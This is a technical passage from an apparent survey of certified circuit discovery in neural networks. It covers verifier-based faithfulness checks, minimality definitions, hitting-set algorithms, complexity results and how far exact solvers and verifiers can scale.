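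The verifier adds one more constraint, that the outputs differ by more than δ, and looks for a solution. A solution is an image on which the circuit fails. If none exists, the circuit is robust.

Many ReLUs need no switch. Throughout the region, the neuron is off if *u* is negative and on if *l* is positive. In the two-neuron model, the second neuron's input runs from −0.7 to −0.1 at a radius of 0.3, so the neuron is always off. At a radius of 0.5, its input runs from −0.9 to 0.1, so it needs a switch. Because a large fraction of ReLUs never change state in a small region, Tjeng and colleagues could verify image classifiers with more than 100,000 ReLUs.

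Hadad and colleagues used a verifier named α,β-CROWN, which tries a faster method before an exhaustive search. It calculates linear upper and lower bounds on each layer's activations from the bounds on the previous layer. If the bounds on the outputs are within the allowed limits, the proof is complete. Otherwise, it picks a neuron that could be on or off, splits the problem into those two cases and calculates the bounds again for each. This is branch and bound, but it branches on the states of neurons instead of the choice of components.

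Splitting is necessary because the first bounds can allow outputs that never occur. Suppose the circuit keeps a neuron whose input can be anything from −1 to 1. If the model and the circuit compute the same value for this neuron, it adds nothing to their difference. But the relaxed constraints let the neuron output anything from 0 to 0.5 when its input is 0, so bounds that treat the model's copy and the circuit's copy separately allow a difference of 0.5. The verifier removes this false difference by splitting both copies into their on and off cases.

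α,β-CROWN came first in the 2026 competition, where it solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track. Ladner and colleagues also list one of its answers as incorrect or lacking a valid counterexample, and another verifier had 94 such answers. A certificate of robustness therefore depends on the verifier being free of bugs. Requiring verifiers to output proofs is still a longer-term goal for the competition.

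### Sampled and certified circuits

Hadad and colleagues compared two versions of greedy deletion. Both try to remove each component once, working back from the last layer. The sampled version removes a component if the circuit stays within δ of the model on three test images of the same class. The certified version removes it only if the verifier proves that the circuit stays within δ throughout the regions around those images. The verifier can run branch and bound for up to 45 seconds per query, and the component stays if this yields no proof.

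They then ran the verifier on the finished sampled circuits to see how many were robust over the same regions. The table gives averages over at least 100 circuits per network.

| Network | Sampled: time (seconds) | Sampled: size | Sampled: robust | Certified: time (seconds) | Certified: size | Certified: robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.23 | 16.5 | 46.5% | 2,971 | 19.2 | 100% |
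| MNIST | 0.31 | 12.6 | 19.2% | 612 | 15.8 | 100% |
| GTSRB | 0.11 | 28.9 | 27.6% | 991 | 29.6 | 100% |
| TaxiNet | 0.01 | 5.8 | 9.5% | 180 | 6.8 | 100% |

The certified circuits are all robust by construction, so the informative figures are the circuit sizes, the running times and how often the sampled circuits fail. On CIFAR-10, certified circuits had about three more filters on average than sampled ones and took roughly 13,000 times as long to find. The percentages exclude the 1% to 5% of sampled circuits on which the verifier timed out.

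However, three images are a very weak test. Adding randomly perturbed images, or searching for the most damaging perturbation, would probably reject many of the fragile circuits in far less time than a proof takes. The comparison includes no such baseline.

Only the check is exact here, because greedy deletion still chooses the components.

The results also depend heavily on the radius and the tolerance. On MNIST, 46% of sampled circuits were robust at a radius of 0.005 and none at 0.05. Over that range, the certified circuits grew from 14.5 of 34 neurons to 28.8, and a circuit that large does little to locate a behaviour. At the standard radius of 0.01, tightening the tolerance δ from 2 to 0.5 increased their size from 15.8 neurons to 22.0.

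A tolerance on one logit also lets the circuit change its answer, because the correct digit's logit can fall by up to δ and nothing limits the other nine. Hadad and colleagues therefore tried another condition on MNIST, which requires the correct digit to keep at least half of its original lead over the runner-up. Under it, sampled circuits averaged 5.2 neurons and 73% were robust, while certified circuits averaged 12.0 neurons.

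The two methods largely agree on which neurons matter. On MNIST at the standard settings, an average of 4.1 neurons appeared only in the certified circuit and 0.8 only in the sampled one. For one CIFAR-10 picture of a bird, the certified circuit included an extra filter in the first layer. Much of the perturbation fell below the bird, and only this filter, of the circuit's four in that layer, had strong positive activations there. Hadad and colleagues suggest the filter may help stabilise the signal, but they offer this as an illustration and did not test it.

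### Patching with a range of activations

A circuit that works when the omitted components are set to zero may fail when they take other values. Patching robustness requires the circuit to work across a range of values. The circuit runs on a fixed image *x*, while the omitted components take the activations they would have on another image *z*′ in a region around *x*. The circuit is patching-robust if its output stays within δ of the model's output on *x* for every *z*′ in that region.

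In the joint network for this test, the model runs on *z*′, which can vary, and the circuit runs on *x*. Wherever the circuit lacks a component, the joint network copies in that component's activation from the model's run.

Hadad and colleagues compared circuits found with zeros, with mean activations and with this certified test.

| Network | Zero patching: size | Zero patching: robust | Mean patching: size | Mean patching: robust | Certified: size | Certified: time (seconds) |
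|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 65.1 | 46.4% | 64.1 | 33.3% | 65.6 | 5,409 |
| MNIST | 20.0 | 58.0% | 19.2 | 55.7% | 17.0 | 715 |
| GTSRB | 32.6 | 38.0% | 33.4 | 40.5% | 34.3 | 2,907 |
| TaxiNet | 5.8 | 57.1% | 5.4 | 63.3% | 5.4 | 176 |

The CIFAR-10 percentages are the least certain, because they leave out the 31% of checks that timed out. The CIFAR-10 circuits also keep about 65 of the 72 filters, probably because δ was only 0.1 in this experiment.

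On MNIST, the certified circuits are smaller than the others despite their stronger guarantee. At a radius of 0.005, they had 11.3 neurons, compared with 19.9 for zero patching. They are smaller because activations from a nearly identical image are close to the original ones, so patching with them disturbs the network less than patching with zeros. At a radius of zero, patching would change nothing, so a circuit with no components would pass.

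A small patching-robust circuit therefore need not produce the behaviour on its own. The components outside it may carry a lot of information about the image, as long as small changes to the image hardly affect what they contribute. Patching with a corrupted prompt is a harsher test, because the new activations come from an input with a different correct answer.

### Four kinds of minimal circuit

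Researchers often call a circuit minimal without saying which changes they have ruled out. Hadad and colleagues distinguish four meanings, and illustrate them with the exclusive-or network described earlier. Its six components are

*v*₁ = *x*₂, *v*₂ = *v*₃ = *x*₁, *v*₄ = *v*₅ = *x*₁ ⊕ *x*₂, *v*₆ = 0

where ⊕ is exclusive-or. A circuit passes if it outputs *x*₂, as the full network does, on all four possible inputs.

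| Kind of minimality | Requirement for a passing circuit | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | Removing at least one particular component makes it fail | All six components |
| Locally minimal | Removing any single component makes it fail | {*v*₁, *v*₂, *v*₃} |
| Subset-minimal | Removing any group of components makes it fail | {*v*₂, *v*₄} |
| Cardinally minimal | No passing circuit has fewer components | {*v*₁} |

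The full network is quasi-minimal because it fails without *v*₁, but it isn't locally minimal because it still works without *v*₆. Hadad and colleagues use the first five components as their example of quasi-minimality, but that circuit is also locally minimal. In {*v*₁, *v*₂, *v*₃}, the two copies of *x*₁ cancel, so removing either one alone breaks the circuit, but removing both does not. No group of components can be removed from {*v*₂, *v*₄} without breaking it.

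Stronger forms of minimality require more checks. Hadad and colleagues find a quasi-minimal circuit using a binary search from Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham. The search puts the components in order and looks for a point where removing the first *m* leaves a circuit that passes, but removing one more does not. With 34 neurons, this takes about six checks.

One pass of greedy deletion takes 34 checks. Without further assumptions, the resulting circuit may not be locally minimal, because a neuron that was essential early in the pass may become removable after others are deleted. Repeating the pass until it deletes nothing guarantees local minimality and takes up to 595 checks.

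### When adding components cannot hurt

The exclusive-or network is difficult because adding a component can break a working circuit. For example, {*v*₁} passes the faithfulness test but {*v*₁, *v*₂} fails. A faithfulness test is monotonic if every circuit that contains a passing circuit also passes.

With a monotonic test, one pass of greedy deletion always ends at a subset-minimal circuit. The algorithm keeps a component *c* only if the current circuit fails without it. Later deletions only shrink the circuit, so any part of the final circuit that lacks *c* is also part of the circuit that failed. Under a monotonic test, every part of a failing circuit also fails. This holds for each component in the final circuit, so removing any group of them makes the circuit fail.

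Hadad and colleagues prove that a test combining input and patching robustness is monotonic under certain conditions. In this test, the circuit runs on an image *z* from one region, while the components outside the circuit take their activations from an image *z*′ in a second region. For every such *z* and *z*′, the output must stay within δ of the model's output on *z*. The second region must contain the first.

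The proof works because adding a component to the circuit restricts the cases in which the circuit must be faithful. Before the component is added, those cases include every activation it could have on the second region's images. Adding it fixes its activation to the one for *z*, which was already one of those possibilities.

This argument also requires a condition that Hadad and colleagues call closure under concatenation. If some components can have one set of activations and the rest can have another, a single image in the region must be able to produce both. Otherwise, adding a component can create a combination of activations that the smaller circuit did not have to handle.

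Suppose two neurons both copy the brightness *p* of the same pixel, which can be anything from 0 to 1, and the output is

10*h*₁ − 10*h*₂

The model always outputs 0. A circuit with no components passes, because both neurons take their values from the same *z*′ and cancel. But the circuit {*h*₁} can take *h*₁ = 0.8 from *z* and *h*₂ = 0.2 from *z*′, which makes it output 6. It fails with δ = 1, even though the smaller circuit passes. No image gives the two neurons different values, so closure does not hold.

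The condition is hard to meet in a network with several layers, because the first layer's activations determine the second's. If the first layer's activations come from one image and the second layer's from another, usually no image would produce both. Hadad and colleagues assume closure in their theorem and do not report checking it for the network they used to test minimality. All the minimality guarantees below depend on the test being monotonic.

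### Blocking sets and hitting sets

Even with a monotonic test, a subset-minimal circuit can be much larger than the smallest one. Suppose a network has four components, *h*, *a*, *b* and *c*. Either *h* alone or *a*, *b* and *c* together can produce the behaviour, but no two of *a*, *b* and *c* can.

If greedy deletion tries *h* first, it removes *h*, because {*a*, *b*, *c*} still passes. It then has to keep the other three components, so it stops with a circuit three times the size of {*h*}. If it had tried *a*, *b* and *c* first, it would have removed all three and found {*h*}. A researcher who doesn't already know the answer has no way to choose the better order.

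To find the smallest circuit, Hadad and colleagues look at which removals cause failure. A blocking set is a group of components such that every circuit without any of them fails. For a monotonic test, it is enough to remove the group from the full network and see whether what remains fails. The smallest blocking sets in this example are

{*h*, *a*}, {*h*, *b*} and {*h*, *c*}

because each removal eliminates *h* and breaks up the trio.

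A hitting set contains at least one member of every blocking set. With a monotonic test, the circuits that pass are exactly the hitting sets:

- If a circuit misses a blocking set entirely, it fails by the definition of a blocking set.
- If a circuit fails, the components outside it form a blocking set, and the circuit contains none of them.

The smallest passing circuit is therefore the minimum hitting set. In the example, {*a*, *b*, *c*} hits all three blocking sets, but {*h*} does so with one component. Finding it is an integer program with a 0-or-1 variable for each component:

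minimise *x*ₕ + *x*ₐ + *x*_b + *x*_c

subject to *x*ₕ + *x*ₐ ≥ 1, *x*ₕ + *x*_b ≥ 1 and *x*ₕ + *x*_c ≥ 1

Minimum hitting set is NP-hard, but modern solvers often handle it well. Hadad and colleagues used the RC2 solver. The problem it solves doesn't include the neural network, because the verifier has already reduced everything relevant about the network to a list of sets.

The same duality appeared earlier in formal explanations of predictions, where the aim is to find a small set of input features, such as pixels, that guarantees the model's prediction whatever values the other features take. Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva used hitting sets to find such sets in 2019, as did Bassan and Katz in 2023. Hadad and colleagues credit this work and apply the idea to a model's internal components.

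Monotonicity is harder to obtain for components than for pixels. Fixing one more pixel can never invalidate an explanation, because it only reduces the number of images that the guarantee must cover. But adding one more neuron to a circuit can make the circuit unfaithful, as with the two cancelling neurons.

### Raising the lower bound in stages

A network may have an enormous number of blocking sets, so the algorithm collects the small ones first. At stage *t* it does the following:

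1. List every group of *t* components that does not contain a blocking set already found.
2. Remove each group from the full network, and ask the verifier whether the rest passes. If it fails, add the group to the list of blocking sets.
3. Find a minimum hitting set for the list.
4. Ask the verifier whether that hitting set passes as a circuit. If it does, stop. Otherwise go on to groups of *t* + 1.

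With *h*, *a*, *b* and *c*, the first stage finds no blocking sets, because the network can lose any single component. The minimum hitting set of an empty list is the empty circuit, which fails. The second stage tests the six pairs and finds the three blocking sets. Their minimum hitting set is {*h*}, which passes, so the algorithm stops after 12 checks.

At every stage, the size of the minimum hitting set is a lower bound on the size of any passing circuit, because a passing circuit must hit every blocking set, including those found so far. Finding more blocking sets can raise this bound but never lower it. A certified circuit from greedy deletion gives an upper bound. If the minimum hitting set itself passes, the optimality gap is zero and the circuit is cardinally minimal.

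Redundancy keeps the bound low. If any one of four neurons can produce the behaviour alone, the only blocking set is all four together. The first three stages therefore find no blocking set, and the bound stays at zero until the fourth, which proves that the circuit must contain at least one neuron. The bound rises fastest when many components are individually essential, since each is a blocking set by itself.

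If the test is not monotonic, the algorithm can return a wrong answer. In the network with two cancelling neurons, the circuit with no components passes the test, but removing either neuron alone makes it fail. The algorithm therefore records {*h*₁} and {*h*₂} as blocking sets, finds the hitting set {*h*₁, *h*₂}, confirms that it passes and returns two neurons as the minimum. Greedy deletion also stops at two neurons.

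### The runs on handwritten digits

Hadad and colleagues tested these minimality methods only on the MNIST network, with 50 images and a separate search for each. They used the combined test with a tolerance of 2 and radii of 0.01 for the circuit's image and 0.012 for the image that supplied the patched activations. Each query joined three networks: the model and the circuit, both run on the circuit's image, and a second copy of the model, run on the other image to supply the activations.

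The team stopped at blocking sets of three components. A network of 34 neurons has 34 single neurons, 561 pairs and 5,984 trios, so each image needs up to 6,579 queries. The queries within a stage are independent, and they ran 14 at a time. With a limit of 30 seconds per query, one image could take almost four hours.

No certified circuit was smaller than the hitting-set bound for its image. In some runs greedy deletion reached the bound, and in others the hitting set passed the combined test. If the test is monotonic, either outcome proves that the circuit is as small as possible. In the remaining runs, the minimum size lies between the bound and the size of the greedy circuit.

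Binary search was the fastest method but produced the largest circuits. Greedy deletion took longer and found smaller ones, and the hitting-set method was the slowest. When the size of the greedy circuit matched the lower bound from the hitting-set method, this showed that no smaller faithful circuit existed.

Timeouts could make the lower bound too high. The verifier may fail to prove within 30 seconds that removing a group is harmless, even when it is, and the bound may be wrong if the algorithm then records that group as a blocking set. To avoid this, the algorithm would have to record a group only when the verifier has found a counterexample. Hadad and colleagues do not report how many queries timed out in this experiment, or how they counted them.

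In one run the algorithm returned an empty circuit, which the team excluded. When every component is patched, the circuit's output is the model's output on the second image. An empty circuit therefore passes whenever the correct digit's logit varies by no more than 2 between the two regions. The test was too lenient to require any neuron, even though the model may have recognised the digit well. A smaller δ or a larger radius would have produced a different minimum, so a claim about the smallest circuit is incomplete without both settings.

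Each of the 50 circuits also concerns only one image and others almost identical to it. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a radius of 0.01 allows a change of about 2.5 brightness levels out of 255. A certificate around one handwritten 7 does not cover a 7 in someone else's handwriting, but interpretability researchers usually want to explain how a model recognises 7s in general. The definition of input robustness allows a region to combine neighbourhoods around many images, but even a large collection would leave out most ways to write a 7. To address this problem, *Certified Circuits* instead certifies that a selection is stable when the dataset changes.

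## How far can exact methods scale?

GPT-2 Small has 144 attention heads, and there are 481,008,528 ways to choose five of them. Testing all of these sets at 1,000 a second would take 5.6 days. Testing all sets of ten would take about 24,000 years at the same rate, and still 24 years on a computer a thousand times faster.

A thousand tests a second is optimistic. In the study that tested all 1,024 combinations of ten heads, a single processor ran less than one test a second. At that speed, even the sets of five would take about 19 years.

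A researcher who doesn't know the right size in advance has to try every subset of every size. At 1,000 subsets a second, this takes about six days for 29 components. Each additional component doubles the time, so a computer a thousand times faster could handle only about ten more in the same time.

Enumeration works for any measure of faithfulness, because it doesn't rely on convexity or monotonicity. For larger problems, an exact method has to rule out subsets without testing them. Whether any method can always do this quickly is a question in complexity theory.

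### NP-hardness

A method runs in polynomial time if its number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. P is the class of yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which a computer can check a proposed solution in polynomial time. An NP-hard problem is at least as hard as everything in NP, so a polynomial-time method for any NP-hard problem would prove that P equals NP. Natarajan proved in 1995 that best-subset selection for linear regression is NP-hard.

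Hardness results of this kind assume that P and NP differ. Most researchers expect they do, but the question was still open when *Quanta Magazine* published *Dual proofs of the longstanding "VP versus VNP" conjecture* in December 2026.

A recent advance in linear programming does not make these problems easy either. Sophie Huiberts's *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!* (November 2026) describes a new strongly polynomial algorithm, meaning one whose number of arithmetic steps does not depend on how many digits the numbers have. But linear programs allow fractional switches, and polynomial-time methods for them have existed for decades. Integer programs are hard because branch and bound may have to solve an enormous number of linear relaxations, even if each one is quick to solve.

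### Which questions about circuits are hard

In *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025) worked out how hard it is to answer many of the questions researchers ask about circuits. They studied multilayer perceptrons, with single neurons as the components. A sufficient circuit is a set of neurons that gives the same output as the full network when the other neurons are deleted. The table separates questions about one given input from questions about every possible input.

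| Question | One input | All inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Is there a sufficient circuit of at most *k* neurons? | NP-complete | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Can deleting at most *k* neurons change the output? | NP-complete | NP-hard |
| Can holding at most *k* neurons at a fixed value change the output? | NP-complete | NP-hard |
| Can patching at most *k* neurons carry over another input's output? | NP-complete | NP-hard |
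| Do some *k* neurons include a member of every sufficient circuit? | NP-hard | NP-hard |
| Does the output survive the loss of any *k* neurons from a given group? | coNP-complete | coNP-hard |
| Which circuit is quasi-minimal? | polynomial time | open |
| Which neurons respond to one set of inputs and not to another? | polynomial time | not applicable |

An NP-complete problem is NP-hard and belongs to NP. For a problem in coNP, a computer can quickly check a counterexample showing that the answer is no, such as a group of neurons whose removal changes the output. Σ₂ᵖ is one level above NP.

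The problem is harder when a circuit must work on all inputs, because even checking a proposed circuit becomes difficult. Checking it on one input takes a single run, but a network with 50 binary inputs has about 10¹⁵ possible input combinations. This difference matters in practice because a computer can efficiently translate an NP-complete problem into a satisfiability (SAT) problem, for which good solvers exist. Adolfi and colleagues point out that this option is not available for sufficient circuits over all inputs. They think the difference partly explains why circuits that look faithful on a dataset often fail elsewhere.

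### A proof by cliques

To prove that finding small sufficient circuits is hard, Adolfi and colleagues show how to turn another hard problem into a neural network. In the clique problem, the task is to find *k* people in a social network who all know one another. The neural network that represents this problem has four layers:

- One input neuron, which outputs 1.
- One neuron for each person, which copies that 1.
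- One neuron for each friendship, which adds the outputs of the two friends and subtracts 1. It outputs 1 only if the circuit includes both friends.
- One output neuron, which outputs 1 only if at least *k*(*k* − 1)/2 friendship neurons do.

Suppose *k* is 4. Four people who all know one another have six friendships, so the output neuron needs six active friendship neurons. A 12-neuron circuit that reproduces the network's output of 1 must therefore contain the input neuron, the output neuron and six friendship neurons, which leaves room for only four people. Four people can have six friendships only if they all know one another, so the circuit exists exactly when the clique does. A fast way to find small circuits would therefore also be a fast way to find cliques.

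This network always has four layers, one input and one output, and its connections have weights of 0 or 1. Restricting the problem to shallow networks with simple weights therefore does not make it easy.

### Small circuits and approximate answers

Researchers usually hope to find small circuits, so a method that was slow only for large ones would still be useful. Its running time might grow like 2ᵏ × *n*, where *k* is the size of the circuit and *n* is the number of components. With *k* = 10 and *n* = 144, that is about 147,000 steps. If the running time grew like *n*ᵏ instead, the method would need about 4 × 10²¹ steps. Complexity theorists call a problem fixed-parameter tractable if some algorithm solves it with the first kind of growth, where the fast-growing factor depends only on *k*.

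Adolfi and colleagues prove that finding a sufficient circuit is not fixed-parameter tractable in the circuit's size, assuming a standard conjecture similar to P ≠ NP. This holds even if the model's depth, largest weight, and numbers of inputs and outputs are also small. Checking whether an output survives the loss of any *k* neurons from a given group is easier. The running time grows exponentially only with the size of the group, so a researcher can check a group of 15 neurons for backups even in a large model.

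Approximate answers are also hard to compute. No polynomial-time method can guarantee a sufficient circuit within a fixed number of neurons of the smallest, or within whatever percentage of the smallest size the researcher chooses. A weaker guarantee, such as a circuit at most twice the smallest size, may still be possible. For the smallest set that includes a member of every sufficient circuit, Adolfi and colleagues rule out guarantees within any fixed multiple of the smallest size.

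### What a quick search can guarantee

A quasi-minimal circuit is easy to find because only one of its neurons has to be shown to be essential. Binary search, which Hadad and colleagues used on their 34-neuron network, needs about 20 tests for a million neurons. It works whether or not the faithfulness test is monotonic, because the full network passes and an empty circuit fails, so if neurons are deleted one at a time, some deletion must turn a pass into a fail.

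The circuit it returns could still contain 999,999 of the million neurons. Deleting neurons with low attribution scores first may give a smaller circuit, but this isn't guaranteed.

Adolfi and colleagues use this result to interpret ACDC, the greedy method that deletes one connection at a time. Because ACDC runs in polynomial time, it is unlikely to solve the hard problem of finding a minimal circuit of bounded size, but it is well suited to finding quasi-minimal ones. They suggest this is why its circuits often contain superfluous parts and vary so much between tasks and settings. It is still an open problem whether a polynomial-time method can find a minimal circuit of any size, meaning one with nothing left to remove.

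### What this implies for trained networks

If P and NP differ, no method can quickly find the smallest sufficient circuit in every network. A method that scales must therefore exploit some property of trained networks, or sometimes fail or run for a very long time.

The theorems do not show that finding circuits is hard in any particular trained network. The proofs use networks built to encode cliques, and a model trained on text may have a structure that makes the search easier. Adolfi and colleagues acknowledge this, but they think the evidence so far suggests that the search is hard in trained models too, because heuristics often find circuits that are unfaithful or larger than necessary. That evidence is weak, since a heuristic can fail on an easy problem.

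Best-subset selection is also NP-hard, but solvers now handle cases with millions of candidates because convex relaxations give useful lower bounds on real data. Researchers have no bound on a circuit's faithfulness that is similarly fast to compute. The lack of one is probably a more immediate obstacle to scaling than NP-hardness.

### How large a regression solvers can certify

The first modern mixed-integer approach, from Bertsimas and colleagues in 2015, handled about 1,000 candidates in minutes to hours. Hazimeh, Mazumder and Saab note in *Sparse Regression at Scale* (2020) that later cutting-plane methods reached about 100,000 candidates, but only with many samples, a strong L2 penalty and weakly correlated features. On typical problems with 10,000 candidates, those methods did not finish in two hours.

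Hazimeh and colleagues wrote a branch-and-bound solver, L0BnB, for linear regression with an L2 penalty and a fixed penalty for each selected feature. They ran it on datasets with up to 8.3 million features, and in some settings it was 5,000 times faster than earlier exact methods. Most features have a weight of zero throughout the search, so the solver updates a small active set and only occasionally checks the others. They also proved that the tightness of its lower bounds depends on the number of nonzero weights, not the number of candidate features. A tight but valid limit *M* on the weights made the solver more than 90 times faster than having no limit.

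OKRidge, a 2023 solver for linear regression with an L2 penalty, also proves optimality. To calculate its bounds, it has to solve systems of linear equations, which makes it less suitable for graphics processors (GPUs). The solver that Liu and colleagues published in March 2026 relies mainly on multiplying matrices by vectors, which GPUs do well. For 16,000 candidates, a GPU cut the time to calculate the first lower bound from 12.5 seconds to 0.9. For 1,000 candidates, the GPU was slower than an ordinary processor because moving the data took longer than the calculation.

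The table shows how long this solver took without a GPU to certify the best *k* features, and the better of Gurobi's and MOSEK's results on the same problem. Every run had a two-hour limit. Santander is a banking dataset, and Dorothea comes from drug discovery.

| Data | Candidates | *k* | Time (seconds) | Subproblems | Final gap | Better commercial result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic, linear | 16,000 | 10 | 72 | 21 | 0 | 100% gap |
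| Synthetic, logistic | 16,000 | 10 | 281 | 67 | 0 | 35% gap |
| Santander, linear | 4,735 | 6 | 345 | 1,359 | 0 | 0.33% gap |
| Santander, linear | 4,735 | 9 | 3,060 | 10,085 | 0 | 0.49% gap |
| Santander, linear | 4,735 | 10 | 7,200 | 18,775 | 0.01% | 0.52% gap |
| Dorothea, logistic | 89,989 | 10 | 66 | 23 | 0 | solved in 2,304 seconds |
| Dorothea, logistic | 89,989 | 25 | 629 | 167 | 0 | 0.12% gap |

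The number of candidates is a poor predictor of how hard certification is. Dorothea has 19 times as many candidates as Santander, but its best ten features took about a minute to certify, while Santander's were not certified within two hours. Santander needed far more subproblems, probably because many different subsets fit its data almost equally well.

Solving time grows with *k*, but much more slowly than the number of subsets. Going from six features to nine on Santander multiplied the number of subsets by about 210 million and the solving time by nine.

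Fast heuristics solve similar problems in seconds but do not prove that their solutions are optimal. The sparse classification method that Liu and colleagues introduced in 2022 repeatedly removes one selected feature and looks for a better replacement. It stops when none of the swaps it tries helps, so a subset that differs in two features could still be better. On credit data with 1,917 candidate features and about 10,000 examples, it chose 19 features in under five seconds.

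### Probing a whole layer

These sizes are large enough for many probes. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not publish the architectures of their strongest models, but open models give an idea of the scale. Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers, each with 32 attention heads and 14,336 MLP neurons, or 1,024 heads and 458,752 neurons in total. One layer has fewer neurons than there are candidates in the table's largest synthetic problems, and the whole model has far fewer than the 8.3 million features in L0BnB's largest dataset. Storing the activations of all its neurons on 10,000 examples would take about 18 gigabytes.

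In 2023, Gurnee and colleagues had to cut each layer to 50 neurons for their exact method. A researcher could now try to certify a probe over the whole layer with the newer solvers, but no study appears to have done so. Activations may behave more like Santander than Dorothea, because neurons in the same layer are often correlated, which tends to leave many subsets with similar losses. The solvers also require an L2 penalty, so the certificate would cover the penalised loss.

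The largest sparse autoencoders have tens of millions of features, more than any dataset in these experiments. But few features are active on any one example, and a solver designed for sparse data might exploit this.

### How large a network verifiers can handle

Certifying a circuit requires a verifier, and an annual competition tests how well verifiers perform. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports the results of seven tools on 25 sets of problems. The table shows how many problems the winner, α,β-CROWN, solved in six of those sets. A problem counts as solved if the tool proves the property or finds a valid counterexample.

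| Network | Parameters | Solved |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | 1,080 of 1,080 |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | 186 of 186 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 125 of 200 |
| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 129 of 200 |
| TinyImageNet image classifier | 3.6 million | 175 of 200 |
| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million | 18 of 18 |

The problems for the transformers and for the CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet classifiers have time limits of 100 seconds. They are harder than average because images that a simple bound could settle were left out.

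The largest network in the table, VGG-16, was not the hardest. Some of its problems allow only one pixel to change, which probably leaves most neurons in the same state. The transformers are about 2,000 times smaller, yet α,β-CROWN solved less than two thirds of their problems. Attention multiplies activations together and passes them through a softmax, which is harder to bound than a ReLU.

These transformers have two or three layers with three heads each, for a total of six or nine heads. Their designers also replaced layer normalisation, a standard part of language models, with a simpler operation. GPT-2 Small has 144 heads and 124 million parameters, and a query about one of its circuits would have to include at least two copies of the model. In July 2026 the same verifier solved 94% of the competition's main problems, but the problems change from year to year, so this does not mean it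 can handle larger transformers.

The sentence classifiers show another difficulty with language. An image's brightness can be changed slightly to make a new image, but a word like "parents" can't be changed slightly in the same sense. Each of these problems therefore uses several rewordings of a sentence. A language model turns every version into a list of 30 numbers, and the verifier must cover the smallest box containing all the lists. The proof applies only to the two-layer classifier that reads the 30 numbers, not to the much larger language model that produced them.

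Methods with weaker guarantees can handle larger networks, but their answers are less reliable. NNV, a tool that includes a statistical method with only probabilistic guarantees, reported proofs for 190 of the 200 CIFAR-100 problems, far more than α,β-CROWN. When Kaulen and colleagues rescored the competition with a small tolerance for rounding errors, 19 of those answers counted as wrong.

Finding the smallest circuit also takes many queries. For a network with 144 components, testing every group of up to three would take 497,784 queries. At 30 seconds per query, with 14 running at once, this would take about 12 days, which is slow but possible. The main obstacle for a model like GPT-2 Small is therefore that no verifier has been shown to answer even one such query.

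### Screening out candidates

A researcher who cannot certify a selection among all the candidates can first narrow them to a shortlist, usually with a quick score, as Gurnee and colleagues did with mean differences. The certificate then covers only the shortlist.

Safe screening removes a candidate only when a lower bound proves it cannot be in an optimal subset. Suppose the best subset found so far has a loss of 0.50, and a relaxation shows that every subset containing neuron 7 has a loss of at least 0.53. The solver can delete neuron 7, and the final certificate will still cover all the original candidates. Atamtürk and Gómez developed such rules for regression in 2020, and Elvira and colleagues cite a version for logistic regression.

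The same reasoning can show that a neuron must be in the best subset. In the cutting-plane example with three neurons, the first cut gives any selection without *x*₂ a cost of at least

0.7288 − 0.0682 − 0.1064 = 0.5542

The pair {*x*₁, *x*₂} has an objective value of 0.5000, so finding it proves that the best selection includes *x*₂. The second cut proves the same for *x*₁. Since the budget is two neurons, there are no other selections to search.

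Researchers could combine the two kinds of screening by finding the best subset of a shortlist, then using that subset's loss to test every neuron outside the shortlist. If the bounds rule out all of those neurons, the certificate extends to the whole layer. If they rule out all but 200, researchers can add those 200 to the shortlist and solve again.

Safe screening needs a lower bound on the loss, so it can't yet be used for measured faithfulness. Circuit searches that keep only the edges with the highest attribution scores use an ordinary shortlist, which may exclude edges that belong to the optimal circuit.

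### Using coarser components

Grouping neurons into larger components also reduces the number of choices. GPT-2 Small has 36,864 MLP neurons, but only 12 attention layers and 12 MLP layers. If each of these 24 layers is a single component, there are about 16.8 million possible circuits, and a computer that tested 1,000 a second would finish in under five hours.

The result would be the best circuit made of whole blocks. Each MLP block contains 3,072 neurons, so a circuit of two blocks has 6,144, even if 200 neurons would be enough. The size of the optimal coarse circuit is therefore only an upper bound on the size of the smallest faithful circuit at a finer level.

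A lower bound on circuit size can carry over to finer components if the faithfulness test is monotonic, meaning that adding components never turns a pass into a fail. Suppose enumeration shows that no circuit of four or fewer blocks passes. Any four neurons lie in at most four blocks, so if a circuit of four neurons passed, the circuit containing all of those blocks would pass too. Therefore, no circuit of four neurons can pass. This bound is weak when the smallest passing circuit has hundreds of neurons, and it may be wrong if the test is not monotonic.

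Retraining a model to shrink its circuits, as in *Circuit Condensation*, can also make enumeration possible. But any certificate then applies to the retrained model, and the original may compute the same behaviour differently.

### Warm starts

A warm start saves time by reusing an earlier solution, and it does not weaken the certificate. The solver can take its first incumbent from a heuristic, because any allowed subset gives a valid upper bound, however it was found. Liu and colleagues and Hazimeh and colleagues also start each relaxation from the solution to its parent in the tree, which is usually close because the two problems differ in only one switch. Interior-point methods, which many commercial solvers use for such relaxations, benefit much less from a good starting point.

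Results for one probe size can help with the next. The best eight-neuron probe, plus any ninth neuron, is a valid incumbent for *k* = 9. A lower bound for *k* = 9 also holds for *k* = 8, because the larger budget also allows every set of eight.

However, a good incumbent cannot make up for weak lower bounds. In the Santander experiments, Gurobi and MOSEK had a good incumbent and still ran out of time.

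### Accepting a gap

Stopping early keeps all the candidates in the problem but weakens the certificate. The 0.01% gap on Santander is nearly as good as a complete proof for showing how well ten features can do, but it doesn't prove that these particular ten are the best.

When a solver minimizes the size of a circuit, it can stop before its lower bound reaches the size of the best circuit found. Sizes are whole numbers, so a lower bound of 14.2 proves that a circuit needs at least 15 components. The solver can stop if a passing circuit with 15 components is already known.

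Adolfi and colleagues prove that even near-minimal circuits are hard to find in the worst case, so accepting a gap does not make the problem easy. On real data, accepting a small gap can still save hours, because solvers usually spend most of their time raising the lower bound. For circuits in language models, however, there is usually no lower bound to report, so the size of the gap is unknown.

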